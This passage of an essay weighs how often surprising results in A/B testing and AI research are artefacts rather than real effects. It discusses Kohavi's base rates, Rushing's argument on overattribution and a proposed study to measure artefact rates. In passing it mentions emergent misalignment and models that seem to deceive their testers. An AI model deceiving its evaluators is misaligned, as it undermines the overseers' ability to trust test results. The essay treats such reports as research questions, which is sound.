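Although bugs are rare in this example, a bug almost certainly caused any gain well above 1%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that real effects follow a bell curve, and some real effects are very large. Two small changes at Bing each raised its advertising revenue by about $100 million a year. In a field that moves as fast as AI, past results are an even worse guide to how large a real improvement can be. Anyone who judged the computer-checked proofs of 2026 by what models could prove in 2023 would have dismissed them all.

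An extreme result can be wrong because of chance, without any bug. A 2023 marketing paper reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each and found gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. In an experiment as small as the original, a realistic effect can reach significance only if chance greatly inflates the estimate. When the Wikimedia Foundation tried rounded corners on its donation box, the estimated effect was −15%. Staff thought this implausible and asked a statistician, who noticed that a bug had unbalanced the two groups.

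### Four rates instead of one

Even within one industry, the rate of false results varies widely. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses the past success rates of ideas at various companies to calculate what share of statistically significant improvements would be due to chance. That share also depends on *power*, the probability that a test detects a real effect.

| Company | Ideas that work | False improvements at 80% power | False improvements at 20% power |
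|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The rate varies tenfold even with the same significance threshold and before counting any bugs. Surprises in machine learning are more varied than changes to web pages, so they need at least four separate rates.

Sudden score jumps most resemble Kohavi's extreme results. If one score leaps while the others stay still, as at Poolside, an artefact is the best first guess. That guess is less convincing when a new model improves on many tests at once. The rate of mundane causes for score jumps is currently an educated guess, but it could become the most reliable of the four rates because a company can log every jump and easily rerun the test.

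When a model predicts something from data that seem unlikely to reveal it, such as beer drinking from knee X-rays, the best first guess is that it uses a shortcut, though race and sex did turn out to be predictable from medical images. Many cases are mixed, so the share of surprises with a mundane cause depends on whether a result counts as an artefact when the network relies only partly on which scanner took the image. Researchers often need new images, taken under different conditions, to settle a case. Even a careful study would probably have to report a wide range for that share.

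Odd model behaviour that other people can reproduce is usually real, so the share of artefacts should be low and the share of mundane causes high. But nearly all the solved cases come from developers who could read the code and logs, and who may not publish the cases they failed to solve. Causes are also hard to classify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that odd behaviour rarely has a single cause, because the data, the training goal, the network's design, the surrounding software and the conversation all interact. It attributes the goblins to two training processes that compounded each other. Any estimate of the share of mundane causes will be rough unless developers open their records.

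Replication rules out many artefacts, so replicated training effects, such as emergent misalignment, should have the lowest rate of them. That rate is hard to estimate because there are so few such effects. If somebody followed up five at random and found that all five were real, the true share of artefacts could still be as high as 45%, since at that rate all five would be real about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The known survivors are also not a random sample, because people remember them for having survived.

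### The opposite error

A surprising result is worth checking even if most surprises in its class are artefacts. Bing would have lost a good deal of money if it had dismissed one in 2013, when changing a few font colours seemed to gain it over $10 million a year. The team was sceptical, repeated the experiment with 32 million users, and got the same result.

Kohavi and colleagues estimate that perhaps one experiment in 500 at Bing is such a breakthrough. At that rate, they calculate, a single significant result has only a 3.1% chance of being real. By the same formula, a second significant result in an independent test raises the chance to 34%, and a third to 89%. A few repetitions can therefore overcome a very low starting rate, as long as the errors are due to chance and not to a bug that every repetition shares.

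A failed repetition can also lead people to doubt a real effect. In 1747 the naval doctor James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured scurvy. He later treated patients with lemon juice that he had concentrated by heating, and he lost faith in the remedy. He did not know that the cure depended on vitamin C, which the heating had destroyed.

With AI systems, many scientists worry more about seeing abilities that are not there. In one well-known video, a program playing the Atari game Breakout seemed to realise it should dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the program had not learned what a wall or a tunnel is, because such programs often fail when the game changes slightly. Psychologists who study animals call this mistake *over-attribution*, and Hans's admirers made it too.

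Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a rule he finds in the work of Marcus and other critics. Under this rule, passing a behavioural test is evidence of a mental ability only if there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as a known feature of the system that would support it. Rushing proves that the rule has an absurd consequence, which an invented example makes easier to see. Suppose the ability is understanding language, the feature is a link between words and the things they refer to, and the chances that a system understands language are as follows.

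| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 90% | 50% |
| Lacks the feature | 30% | 10% |

A pass makes understanding more likely in both rows, and the feature makes it more likely in both columns, as the critics would accept. But the rule also requires that a pass change nothing when nobody knows whether the system has the feature. Suppose 10% of the systems that pass have it. A system that passes then has a 36% chance of understanding (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%). For the chance to be the same after a failure, 65% of the systems that fail must have the feature (0.65 × 50% + 0.35 × 10%). Failing the test would then be better evidence of the feature than passing it. As Rushing puts it, a rubbish bin would become more likely to have the feature after failing to answer a question.

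A milder version of the rule treats a pass as very weak evidence. Rushing argues that this usually leads to the same absurdity unless passing is very common, which he thinks is implausible for sophisticated behaviour. This argument is less convincing because fluent answers, though rare among objects in general, are common among language models, whether or not they understand anything. A fluent answer from a language model can therefore be weak evidence without any contradiction.

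Rushing's alternative is to consider every cause that might have produced the behaviour, weigh each by how plausible it is and how well it predicts what happened, and revise the theories when the behaviour is unexpected. This approach also applies to surprising results in general. If researchers accepted only results whose mechanism was known, they would have rejected the prediction of race from X-rays. A possible danger, such as a model that seems to deceive its testers, can be worth investigating even if nine out of ten such reports are artefacts.

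### A study that would measure the rate

The missing evidence would not be very hard to collect. A research group could do it in six steps:

1. Choose the sources in advance, for example all papers at certain conferences and all announcements by certain companies over one year.
2. Show a panel of experts how each experiment worked but not how it came out, and ask them to predict the result. Register it as a surprise if it falls well outside their predictions.
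3. Record the exact claim, the date and which of the four classes it belongs to, before anyone has had time to check it.
4. Draw a random sample from each class and pay independent teams to investigate it. Otherwise people will mostly check the results they already distrust.
5. Two years later, have two people code each case separately by written rules. They should record whether the result was real, whether the model did what was claimed and whether the cause was ordinary, and they should be able to list several causes or answer "unresolved".
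6. Publish the bounds for each class, along with how often the two coders disagreed.

The button study included a small version of the second step. Before the first two repetitions had results, Kohavi and colleagues asked people with experience of more than ten A/B tests to predict the effect of rounded corners. The median of the 87 predictions was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%, so the reported 55% was clearly a surprise. However, these people had seen a link to the original paper, and a proper panel should not know the result.

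Ioannidis warned that exploratory research is hard to register in advance because researchers do not yet know what they are looking for. This study avoids that problem by registering results when somebody announces them. It would still miss surprises that companies explain or abandon in private, unless some companies shared their internal logs.

About 100 cases per class would be enough for a useful answer. If half of them were artefacts, the margin of error from sampling would be about 10 percentage points either way. Unresolved cases would probably be a bigger problem, because if a fifth of the cases were still open after two years, they would add 20 percentage points to the range of possible rates. Researchers who knew about the study might also check their work more carefully than usual, which would lower the measured rate. The rates would change as developers fixed common faults and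 models improved, so somebody would have to repeat the study every few years.
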